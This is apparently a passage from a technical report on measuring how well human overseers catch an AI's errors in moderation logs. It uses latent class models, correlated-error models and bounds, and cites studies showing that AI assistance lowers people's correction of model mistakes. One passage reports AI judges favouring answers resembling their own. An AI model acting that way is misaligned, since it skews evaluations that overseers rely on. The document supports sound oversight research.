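The news reports illustrate a general result. John Uebersax proved in 1988 that when a model's latent classes don't match the truth, it can only understate error rates or get them right, provided that two conditions hold. Spencer sets out the conditions and extends the result. In terms of the platform, they are:

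1. Each rater flags posts in the latent "harmful" class at least as often as posts in the latent "harmless" class.
2. Once a post's latent class is fixed, its true status says nothing more about the raters' verdicts.

Suppose 80% of the truly harmless posts are in the latent "harmless" class, where a reviewer flags 5%, and the other 20% are in the latent "harmful" class, where she flags 90%. Her true false positive rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 90% = 22%, but the model's estimate is 5%. Any such mismatch between the classes and the truth makes the estimate too low, because some harmless posts are in the class she flags more often. For the same reason, the model underestimates how often she misses harmful posts.

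An analyst can check the first condition from the fitted model. The second is harder to defend, and it fails for the kind of overseer an organisation would most like to have. Suppose most reviewers clear posts in coded slang, so the model puts those posts in its "harmless" class. One reviewer understands the slang and flags them. Even within that latent class, her verdicts still depend on whether a post is actually harmful. The model counts her correct flags as false alarms and so overstates her error rate. Spencer gives a more extreme counterexample, in which some other feature of the case fully determines the verdicts and the model estimates a false positive rate near 100% when the true rate is 50%.

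Spencer's extension covers cases that differ in observable ways, such as the strength of the evidence in a trial. The true error rate may then be lower than the model's estimate, but only by a margin that the analyst can estimate from the data. In the 271 criminal trials described earlier, that margin is 0.3 percentage points for juries, so their estimated 25% chance of convicting a defendant who was not guilty is effectively a minimum. For judges the margin is 18 points, so their estimated 37% chance could be as low as 19%, before allowing for sampling error.

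The result applies to error rates but not to the number of errors of each kind. That number also depends on the base rate, which the model can overestimate or underestimate.

### Two checks against known answers

Spencer compares fitted models with the truth in two datasets. The first, described earlier, covers three hearing tests and comes from *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*. The second comes from Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, who asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways about bad grades and looked up the true answers in the registrar's records.

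| | False positive rate, true | False positive rate, model | Miss rate, true | Miss rate, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Ever received a D or F?" | 2.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| "Ever received a failing grade?" | 1.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| "What was your worst grade?" | 2.9% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

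(The second survey question also mentioned "unsatisfactory" grades.) The model understated eleven of the twelve error rates, and the exception is small enough to be chance. The understatement is severe for the hearing tests. The first test flags 66% of impaired people and 40% of unimpaired people, which is only modestly better than guessing, but the model's estimates make it look like a good test.

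In the survey, the first and third questions appear almost free of misses, although about a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade denied it. This is probably because people who have forgotten a bad grade, or want to hide it, will deny it however the question is worded. The model's latent class is therefore closer to "people who admit to a bad grade" than to "people who received one". Shared misses like these lower the estimated base rate. The error rates in the table imply that about 60% of the graduates had received a D or F, but the model's estimate is about 45%. Shared false alarms raise the estimate, as happened for hearing loss, where the true rate was 42% and the estimate was 54%.

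The model did better at ranking. It correctly identified the second survey question as by far the worst at uncovering bad grades and ordered the hearing tests correctly by miss rate. Comparisons between overseers may likewise be reliable when all of them share errors with the AI to a similar degree, but they become unreliable when some share more than others, as with the overseer who understands coded slang.

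### People and models on the same questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on human and AI errors. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions ask whether a household robot should refuse a task or whether an AI's message is deceptive, and others test cultural knowledge or reasoning. Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, answered the same questions. For each question and condition, the human answer is the most common answer among about three raters.

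In the blind condition the raters had no AI assistance. They were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, divided as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, 9 points more than the 13% (0.375 × 0.347) expected if their errors were independent. People were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with the 62.5% expected under independence.

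On Shi and colleagues' 3,163 test questions, φ was 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. A person was therefore a more useful check on a model than another model was. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. On one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet correctly refused 2 that people accepted.

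These figures may not apply to a deployed system. Shi and colleagues chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, to have errors to study. The errors of a 95% accurate AI may differ in kind. The raters were also not specialists. Pooling three answers removes some individual slips, which are the errors least likely to coincide with a model's.

Mistakes in the answer key also look like shared errors, because a person and a model who both answer correctly are then both marked wrong. The study required answer keys to be at least 90% accurate. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random and every question had two possible answers, correcting them would reduce the excess from 9.0 points to 7.9, so mistakes in the key explain little of the overlap.

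### The effect of AI assistance

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short argument. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. The last row of the table is calculated from the published shares.

| | Sonnet: blind | Sonnet: assisted | Gemini: blind | Gemini: assisted |
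|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| φ between people and model | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

With AI assistance, people's overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the models' errors. On questions the model got right, their accuracy rose 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 with Gemini's, which roughly offset the loss on questions the model got wrong. Assisted people's errors overlapped with the model's at least as much as the two models' errors did with each other.

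Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. In one of those questions, a trading agent told its manager that it had received an insider tip. All three blind raters correctly judged the message not deceptive. The three assisted raters saw arguments for both answers and all judged it deceptive, as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than the blind raters.

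Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to conditions at random, so differences between the groups could account for part of the change. They also compared raters' answers with each model's separate benchmark answers, which sometimes differed from the advice on the screen. However, the fall of about 15 points appeared with both models and both kinds of assistance, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers is consistent with it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed raters a model's two most likely answers on questions where its confidence was low. The raters' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

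### What the three-rater formula makes of these data

The blind answers can illustrate how far the three-rater formula can go wrong. The illustration treats each of the 3,163 test questions as if it had only two possible answers, so two raters who are both wrong count as agreeing. People were right on 64.6% of these questions, Sonnet on 67.0% and Gemini on 64.9%.

The agreement rates are calculated from the share of questions on which at least one of two raters was right. For people and Sonnet, this share was 79.1%. Doubling it and subtracting each rater's accuracy gives a disagreement rate of 2 × 79.1 − 64.6 − 67.0 = 26.6%, so they agreed on 73.4% of questions. At least one rater was right on 78.1% of questions for people and Gemini, and on 74.9% for Sonnet and Gemini.

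| Pair | Agreement if independent | Observed agreement | 2 × observed − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and Sonnet | 55% | 73.4% | 0.468 |
| People and Gemini | 54% | 73.3% | 0.466 |
| Sonnet and Gemini | 55% | 82.1% | 0.642 |

The formula then gives these estimates:

- People: √(0.468 × 0.466 / 0.642) = 0.58, so an accuracy of 79%.
- Sonnet: √(0.468 × 0.642 / 0.466) = 0.80, or 90%.
- Gemini: √(0.466 × 0.642 / 0.468) = 0.80, or 90%.

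All three accuracy estimates are too high, because the formula attributes all agreement beyond chance to skill. The models' estimates rise most because the models share more errors with each other than with the human panel. The formula multiplies by the models' agreement with each other when estimating either model's accuracy, but divides by it when estimating the panel's. The models therefore look excellent and the panel mediocre, although all three are nearly equally accurate. An organisation that believed these estimates might well remove the human panel.

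The estimates also imply that people would catch 79% of Sonnet's errors, more than double the true figure of 37%. They imply that people would wrongly override 21% of its correct answers, which is close to the true figure of 22%.

Many of the real questions had more than two possible answers, so two wrong raters could give different answers. That would lower their agreement and bring the estimates down somewhat. When the only verdicts are harmful and harmless, two raters who are both wrong about an item must agree, so a log of these verdicts lacks this protection against overestimates.

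### How common the overlap is

Xu and colleagues earlier compared people with GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, on a different mix of questions. The model answered 68.9% correctly and people answered 49.9% correctly. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of all questions, compared with about 15.5% if their errors were independent. This implies a φ of roughly 0.3, somewhat lower than in the later study. Even so, people would have corrected less than a third of the model's errors.

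Forecasting studies report higher correlations. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. The 0.96 is probably weak evidence of shared reasoning, because errors also correlate when outcomes are unpredictable. If an event has a 50% chance and two forecasters both say so, their errors will be identical whatever happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, which is probably weak evidence for the same reason.

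Overlap between models' errors matters when an organisation uses AI judges as extra raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average φ of 0.39 among nine AI judges. In general, n equally correlated judges are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes, which here is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

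Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, matching each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that mistakes overlap more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

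Goel and colleagues also observed AI judges favoring answers that resembled their own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

### Why the errors coincide

If a log mixes easy and hard cases, raters will tend to succeed together on the easy ones and fail together on the hard ones, even if their errors are independent within each group. On the test questions used by Shi and colleagues, people and Sonnet were both wrong 9.2 points more often than independent errors would predict. Calculating the expected rate separately for each dataset reduces this excess to 7.5 points, so differences in difficulty between datasets explain only about a fifth of it. Questions within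 a dataset also vary in difficulty, which must explain some of the rest. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty was not the main reason better models made more similar mistakes.

Raters can also share a false belief. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, and may pick up people's mistakes from it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people's and models' answers to simple reasoning problems. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, the answers of one model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with individual people's answers as strongly as those people's first answers correlated with their second answers to the same problems. This is consistent with the model having learned people's mistakes, but doesn't prove where its mistakes came from.

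Models also share other sources of error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) lists training data, model family and post-training. Model family is not always the main source. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities such as those in back-of-the-envelope physics problems, and models from the same family did not make noticeably more similar errors than models from different families. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared errors either.

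The task itself can mislead both the overseer and the AI. About a fifth of the questions in Shi and colleagues' collection asked which of two replies a user had preferred, but left out earlier parts of the conversation that the user had seen. In one, a reply ended with a question about a film. Both models chose the other reply and told raters that the film question was irrelevant, although it may have referred to something the user had said earlier. On a moderation platform, the AI and the reviewer usually see the same cropped post and follow the same written policy, so a missing reply or a badly drafted rule can lead both to the same wrong verdict.

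These causes need different responses. Extra context or a clearer policy can remove errors that come from the task, and an overseer with different knowledge can catch a false belief that the AI and the other reviewers share. Asking the AI to think differently is less reliable. Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make a model's errors differ from people's. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.96 to 0.50 on ForecastBench and made it negative on the social science experiments. Most of the other prompts barely changed the correlation, and one raised it to 0.995.

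## Choosing a model of dependent errors, or reporting bounds instead

When raters share errors, an analyst can either add terms for the shared errors to the latent class model and estimate them, or report a range instead of a single figure. Estimating them takes more raters, because each new term is another unknown and the Dawid-Skene model already uses all seven free numbers that three raters supply.

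### Three models of shared errors

The most direct method adds a covariance, c, to the chance that two raters both flag a harmful post. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, write it for medical tests in this form:

P(both flag) = Se₁ × Se₂ + c

The chance that both clear the post rises by the same c, and each of the two ways to disagree becomes less likely by c. If each rater flags 90% of harmful posts, the share that both miss is 1% under independence and 5.5% when c is 4.5 points, though each rater still flags 90%. Here c cannot exceed 9 points, because the share that both flag is 81% under independence and cannot exceed the 90% that each rater flags.

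A second model attributes shared errors to the difficulty of the case. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, give each case a hidden value s, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and let every rater's sensitivity depend on it:

P(rater flags a harmful post) = 1/(1 + e^(−(α + βs)))

The number α sets the rater's sensitivity on a typical post, and β sets how much that sensitivity changes with difficulty. A rater with 65% sensitivity on a typical post and a β of 1 flags 83% of harmful posts that are one standard deviation easier than average and 41% of those one standard deviation harder. Since all raters face the same s, they tend to miss the same posts. This model needs less data than GLAD because it estimates only how widely difficulty varies, not the difficulty of each post. But a single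 scale of difficulty can't describe a panel in which two reviewers tend to miss one kind of harmful post and two AI models tend to miss another.

An Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, puts a coupling W between each pair of raters. With J equal to 1 for a flag and 0 for a clearance, the probability of a set of verdicts on a harmful post is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ)

where the first sum runs over raters and the second over pairs. Holding the other verdicts fixed, a flag from one rater multiplies the odds of a flag from the other by e^W, so a coupling of 1 makes those odds 2.7 times higher. Medical statisticians call this a latent class log-linear model. Its probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, whereas covariances need limits that become awkward with many raters.

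R raters supply 2ᴿ − 1 free numbers, and the Dawid-Skene model uses 2R + 1 of them. Counting the rest gives the smallest panel that each model could work with:

| Shared errors the model allows | Unknowns added | Fewest raters |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, on harmful posts only | 1 | 4 |
| Shared difficulty, equally strong for all raters, on both kinds of post | 2 | 4 |
| Shared difficulty, with a separate strength for each rater and kind of post | 2R | 5 |
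| Every pair, with the same coupling on both kinds of post | R(R − 1)/2 | 4 |
| Every pair, with a separate covariance or coupling for each kind of post | R(R − 1) | 5 |

In the last two rows, the smallest panel leaves no numbers for checking the fit. Even with enough numbers, the solution may not be unique. An organisation with one AI would therefore need at least three people to judge the same posts blind. Veterinary researchers face the same shortage. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) presents an algorithm designed to keep the number of unknowns down.

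### Gains from modelling dependence

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, begin with an invented panel of three AI judges whose error patterns are fully known. Half of the cases are truly "yes". Judges 1 and 3 vote alike 93% of the time, and judge 2 usually differs from them. Suppose judge 1 votes "no" and the other two vote "yes":

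| | If the answer is "yes" | If the answer is "no" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of these votes | 0.019% | 0.483% | 4% |
| Chance under independence | 7.0% | 0.23% | 97% |

The bottom row multiplies the three judges' correct individual rates, yet it gives the opposite answer with near certainty. These votes occur in only about one case in 400, and across all eight combinations of votes the independence rule is right 83.8% of the time, against 86.2% for the true model. The panel is also unusual, since judges 1 and 3 vote "yes" far more often when the answer is "no".

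The gains on real data are larger. Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a news summary was accurate. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted each method without the correct answers, then compared the method's combined labels with those answers to score it.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
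|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Independence with estimated weights (Dawid-Skene) | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising, separate couplings for each answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

The best Ising model beats Dawid-Skene by 7 or 8 points on every task. When the couplings are the same for both answers, they cancel out of Bayes' rule, and the result is still a weighted vote, but with better weights. When the couplings differ between answers, the pattern of agreement also counts as evidence. For example, judges may tend to give the same answer as each other on positive cases, usually but not always the right one. When they agree on the wrong answer, a method that assumes independence treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence for it. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that in such a setting this method keeps making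 errors on a fixed share of cases however many judges are added, while the correct model's error shrinks to zero.

These scores measure the combined labels, not whether the fitted model recovered each judge's sensitivity and specificity, which an organisation needs to assess an overseer. Keddie and colleagues tested that recovery in medical simulations of 500 people who each took five tests: four similar blood tests and a culture whose errors were independent of theirs. When the blood tests shared errors among infected people and the model ignored this, its 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of simulations. Modelling shared difficulty among infected people raised that to 97%. Ignoring the dependence therefore did the most harm to estimates for the independent test, much as the reviewer who understands coded slang looks worse than she is. When no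 errors were shared, the extra term reduced precision by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it even when it may not be needed.

In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, using simulated data that resembled four sets of medical tests and came from three models of dependence. They fitted log-linear models with couplings for the pairs of tests whose errors were dependent. This reduced bias wherever assuming independence had caused it, but did not always remove it. In the simulations based on childhood tuberculosis, 2,000 patients were too few for accurate estimates. Even the model that had generated the data overstated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 percentage points on average.

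An analyst rarely knows which pairs to include. Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried including every pair, with a prior that pulls each coupling towards zero unless the data support it. When test results depended on each other only among sick patients, this worked about as well as knowing the pairs. When they did so among both sick and healthy patients, the fitting procedure converged in 78% of datasets overall, and in only 43% to 59% of the largest ones.

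### Can the data choose the model?

Analysts often can't choose a model of dependence by how well it fits the log. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that with only a few tests, comparisons of fit may not distinguish between dependence structures, even though the wrong structure can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. According to NIH, the US medical research agency, Albert and Dodd's follow-up work found that having true answers for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed structure.

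Keddie and colleagues provide a real example from 320 feverish patients in Thailand, who took four blood tests and a culture for melioidosis, a bacterial infection:

| Where the blood tests share errors | Culture's sensitivity | ELISA's specificity | IHA's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (independence) | 61% | 97% | 87% |
| Among infected patients | 60% | 97% | 84% |
| Among uninfected patients | 74% | 88% | 75% |
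| Among both | 67% | 95% | 76% |

ELISA and IHA are two of the blood tests. The last model predicted the data best, but the two above it did almost as well, and their estimates of the culture's sensitivity are 14 percentage points apart. Sampling error accounts for some of the spread, since the 95% interval in the third row runs from 59% to 97%.

A more modest aim is to detect that independence has failed, which usually takes at least four raters. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) found in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* that the usual tests lack power at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies. When many combinations of results are rare, they found it better to simulate data from the fitted model and compare the model's misfit to the simulated data with its misfit to the real data.

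The 2024 study by Okkaoglu and colleagues covers the widest range of conditions. They simulated four tests, with tests 1 and 2 sharing errors among sick patients. They varied the accuracy of the tests, the base rate, the strength of the dependence and the sample size, which gave 504 scenarios with 1,000 datasets each. They fitted the independence model to these datasets and applied three checks. One compares the observed and fitted correlations of each pair of tests, and the other two, G² and χ², compare observed and fitted counts.

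| | Pair correlations | G² | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected some misfit, all datasets | 74% | 65% | 68% |
| Detected some misfit, 500 patients | 59% | 42% | 51% |
| Detected some misfit, 5,000 patients | 87% | 81% | 81% |
| Located misfit at tests 1 and 2 (correct) | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Located misfit at tests 3 and 4 (wrong) | 65% | 50% | 50% |

The model overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst scenarios. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value in only 18% of datasets.

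The checks usually point to the wrong pair because the model fits the strongest agreement first. Suppose all four tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the base rate is 50%. If errors were independent, every pair would agree 82% of the time, but shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The model fits this by assigning those two tests higher accuracy, which brings their fitted agreement to 86%. This also lowers the fitted agreement between tests 3 and 4 to 79%, while their observed agreement is still 82%. The larger gap is therefore between tests 3 and 4, and an analyst might respond by adding a coupling between them even though their errors are independent.

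The checks worked mainly when tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than tests 1 and 2. The accurate pair then agreed most, the model fitted that pair correctly, and the excess agreement of the weaker pair stood out. Similarly, if two excellent raters judged the same posts on a moderation platform, the checks could reveal that two weak reviewers share mistakes. They are less likely to reveal that an accurate overseer and an accurate AI share mistakes.

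Poor fit is also an unreliable sign of bias. In the 2026 simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the independence model was a poor fit to data resembling HIV test results but still estimated the tests' accuracy without bias. Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, found the opposite problem with rapid tests for leptospirosis in Tanzania. A hidden third state, beyond "infected" and "not infected", biased the estimates substantially, although the usual checks would not routinely detect it. On a moderation platform, the news reports that quote threats would be such a third state.

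### Bounds that allow any dependence

Since the log seldom identifies the right model, an analyst may prefer to assume nothing about dependence. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that the log then contains no information about the base rate, however many raters it covers. The proof takes one line. Let q(r) be the observed share of posts with the pattern of verdicts r, and suppose that harmful and harmless posts both produce each pattern with probability q(r). For any base rate p,

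p × q(r) + (1 − p) × q(r) = q(r)

so every base rate from 0% to 100% fits the log exactly. In such a world, all the raters might react to swearing, which happens to be equally common in harmful and harmless posts. They would agree often and know nothing.

Assuming that an overseer flags harmful posts at least as often as harmless ones doesn't narrow the possible range of the base rate, the share of posts that are harmful, because the two flagging rates could still be equal. Requiring a small gap between them narrows the range very little. Suppose an overseer flags 24% of all posts. If she must flag at least 25% of harmful posts and at most 23% of harmless ones, the base rate could still be anywhere from 1.3% to 96%.

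What narrows the range is accuracy verified elsewhere. Let m be the share of posts a rater flags, and suppose testing has shown that her sensitivity is at least a and her specificity at least b. She flags at least a share a of the harmful posts, so p × a cannot exceed m. Her flags also cannot exceed all the harmful posts plus a share 1 − b of the harmless ones. Together these give

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ m/a

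If an AI flags 26% of posts, with a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 88%, the base rate is between 0.14/0.88 = 16% and 0.26/0.85 = 31%. These limits hold no matter which errors the AI shares with other raters. With several verified raters, the analyst takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Chen and colleagues applied this to 1,000 responses that three language models had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had found 65% of them toxic.

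| | Share flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Range for the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 56% | 80% | 87% | 50% to 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 66% | 85% | 39% to 73% |
| Claude-2 | 27% | 35% | 86% | 16% to 79% |

The combined range is the same as GPT-4's because the weaker models don't narrow it. A calculation using every combination of the three verdicts produced the same range. Allowing for sampling error in the measured accuracies widened the range to between 47% and 74%. If the analyst had recorded only how many models flagged each response, and not which ones, the range would have been 35% to 73%, nearly twice as wide as GPT-4's. An organisation should therefore store each rater's verdict separately.

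The method depends on verified accuracy carrying over to new cases. Chen and colleagues had only the number of flags for a larger collection of 28,194 responses, so they used the models' average accuracy on the first 1,000 to estimate that between 55% and 100% of the larger collection was toxic. But the models flagged 61.6% of the new responses on average, more than the 60.1% their earlier average sensitivity would predict even if every response were toxic. The models must have behaved differently on the larger collection, either by catching a larger share of toxic responses or by raising false alarms more often. If false alarms became more frequent, the 55% lower limit no longer holds.

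### From base rates to the overseer's accuracy

The impossibility proof applies to overseers too. An overseer who flags 24% of posts could have a sensitivity of only 24% if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, or 100% if all of hers match it. The formula for the base rate can't be used to bound her accuracy, because it takes accuracy as its input. The analyst can instead use Obradović's method for a reference test with known error rates.

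In the three-rater example, the AI flagged 2,600 of the 10,000 posts. Suppose testing has established that its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Then 2,000 posts are harmful, and the AI caught 1,800 of them, missed 200 and wrongly flagged 800 harmless ones.

The overseer flagged 1,520 of the 2,600 posts the AI flagged and cleared the other 1,080. At worst, all 1,080 were harmful and she also missed the 200 harmful posts the AI missed, so she caught 720 of the 2,000 harmful posts, or 36%. At best, all 1,520 were harmful and she caught the 200 the AI missed, for a total of 1,720, or 86%. She could have repeated anywhere from none to all of the AI's 1,000 errors.

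Also verifying the second reviewer's accuracy (70% sensitivity and 90% specificity) helps slightly. That reviewer cleared 1,260 of the posts the AI flagged and missed only 600 harmful posts in all, so at least 660 of the 1,260 are false alarms by the AI. The overseer flagged only 504 of the 1,260, so she must have cleared at least 156 of the AI's false alarms, which is 16% of its errors.

| Assumption or verified information | Overseer's sensitivity | Catch rate |
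|---|---|---|
| She flags harmful posts at least as often as harmless ones | 24% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| The AI's accuracy | 36% to 86% | 0% to 100% |
| The AI's and the second reviewer's accuracy | 44% to 86% | 16% to 100% |
| Conditional independence | 80% | 88% |

(The catch rate assumes that she would override the AI whenever they disagree.) The third row does not overstate what the data show, but its range is too wide for most decisions. The last row is precise only because it relies on an assumption that the previous section's evidence contradicts.

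### Varying the assumed correlation

A sensitivity analysis covers the cases between those rows. It assumes a specific value for the correlation between errors, computes the estimates, and repeats this for every value that seems plausible. A spreadsheet is enough for the first three-rater example, where each rater is as accurate on harmful posts as on harmless ones. In that example, the overseer and the AI agreed on 81.5% of posts, the overseer and the second reviewer on 71%, and the AI and the second reviewer on 77%.

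Write e for a rater's edge over a coin toss and φ for the correlation of correctness between the overseer and the AI. Their agreement then satisfies

2 × agreement − 1 = e₁e₂ + φ√((1 − e₁²)(1 − e₂²))

Suppose for now that the second reviewer shares errors with neither of them.

1. Choose a value for φ, such as 0.2.
2. Guess the overseer's accuracy, say 82.6%, which is an edge of 0.652.
3. Find the other edges from the two remaining pairs. The second reviewer's is 0.42/0.652 = 0.644, and the AI's is 0.54/0.644 = 0.839.
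4. Put the overseer's and the AI's edges into the formula. The result is 0.547 + 0.2 × 0.413 = 0.63, which matches their observed agreement. If it did not match, the guess would need adjusting.
5. Convert the edges to accuracies, a for the overseer and b for the AI. The catch rate is a − φ√(a(1 − a) × b/(1 − b)), or 57%.

Repeating the steps gives this table, in which every row reproduces the three agreement rates exactly:

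| φ | Overseer's accuracy | AI's accuracy | Second reviewer's accuracy | Catch rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 95% | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 94% | 81% | 70% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 92% | 82% | 57% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 89% | 84% | 46% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 78% | 86% | 88% | 37% | 15% |

Verified labels from the organisation's own cases are the best guide to the range of φ. Without them, 0.4 is a reasonable upper end, since that is roughly the correlation measured between people and models working separately on difficult questions. The organisation would then report an accuracy of 78% to 85% and a catch rate of 37% to 85%. Sampling error widens these ranges, but with 1,000 posts its effect is much smaller than that of the uncertainty in φ.

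In every row, the AI is more accurate than the overseer, so letting her override it at every disagreement would make decisions worse. Her false override rate also hardly changes from row to row. But the ranking of the two reviewers reverses when φ is slightly above 0.2, so the log is not a good reason to prefer either of them.

The other correlations also need to be varied. If only the two reviewers share errors, a correlation of 0.1 between them lowers the overseer's estimated accuracy to 82% and raises the AI's to 99%. At 0.12 the AI would have to be 100% accurate, and any higher value is inconsistent with the observed agreement unless another pair also shares errors.

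## Handling overseers who saw the AI's answer before deciding

Most override logs record decisions by people who had already seen the AI's answer. These decisions mix the person's own judgement with the AI's, but the methods that use three raters or two groups of cases require verdicts that the raters reached separately.

### The override equation

An overseer's overrides are of two kinds: correct ones, where the AI was wrong, and false ones, where it was right. Adding the two gives

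override rate = AI error rate × catch rate + (1 − AI error rate) × false override rate

However much an overseer relied on the AI, her overrides consist of the AI errors she catches and the correct answers she wrongly overrides. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of cases and she overrides it on 6%. Then 0.06 = 0.05 × catch rate + 0.95 × false override rate. This equation has two unknowns, and any catch rate from 0% to 100% satisfies it with some false override rate.

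The final decisions contain the AI errors she let through and the errors she introduced. Substituting the override equation gives

final error rate = AI error rate + override rate − 2 × AI error rate × catch rate

| Catch rate | False override rate | Share of overrides that are right | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3% | 0% | 11% |
| 50% | 3.7% | 42% | 6% |
| 60% | 3.2% | 50% | 5% |
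| 80% | 2.1% | 67% | 3% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 83% | 1% |

The overseer improves on the AI only if more than half of her overrides are right, which here means a catch rate above 60%. Even if we know the AI's error rate exactly, we can't tell from the log whether she meets that condition.

A change of AI version provides a second equation for her catch rate and false override rate only if both rates stay the same. Suppose a new version is wrong on 10% of cases, and her override rate rises to 10%. If neither rate changed, subtracting one equation from the other shows that they differ by 0.04/0.05 = 80 percentage points, which gives a catch rate of 82% and a false override rate of 2%. But the same override rates would also appear if she became warier of the worse version, so that her catch rate rose from 50% to 65% while her false override rate stayed just under 4%. This is a real possibility. *A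 Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research finding that people's reliance on a system varies with the accuracy they observe.

### Copying and the three-rater formula

A third rater doesn't solve the problem if the overseer sometimes copies the AI. Suppose the overseer would be 75% accurate on her own, but she copies a 90% accurate AI on 60% of cases, regardless of whether it is right. The third rater, who sees nobody else's verdict, is 80% accurate. Apart from the copying, all errors are independent, and each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of case.

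Her final accuracy is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 75% = 84%. She agrees with the AI on every case she copies and on 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the others, so she agrees with it on 88% of all cases.

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer and AI | 88% | 0.76 |
| Overseer and blind reviewer | 70.4% | 0.408 |
| AI and blind reviewer | 74% | 0.48 |

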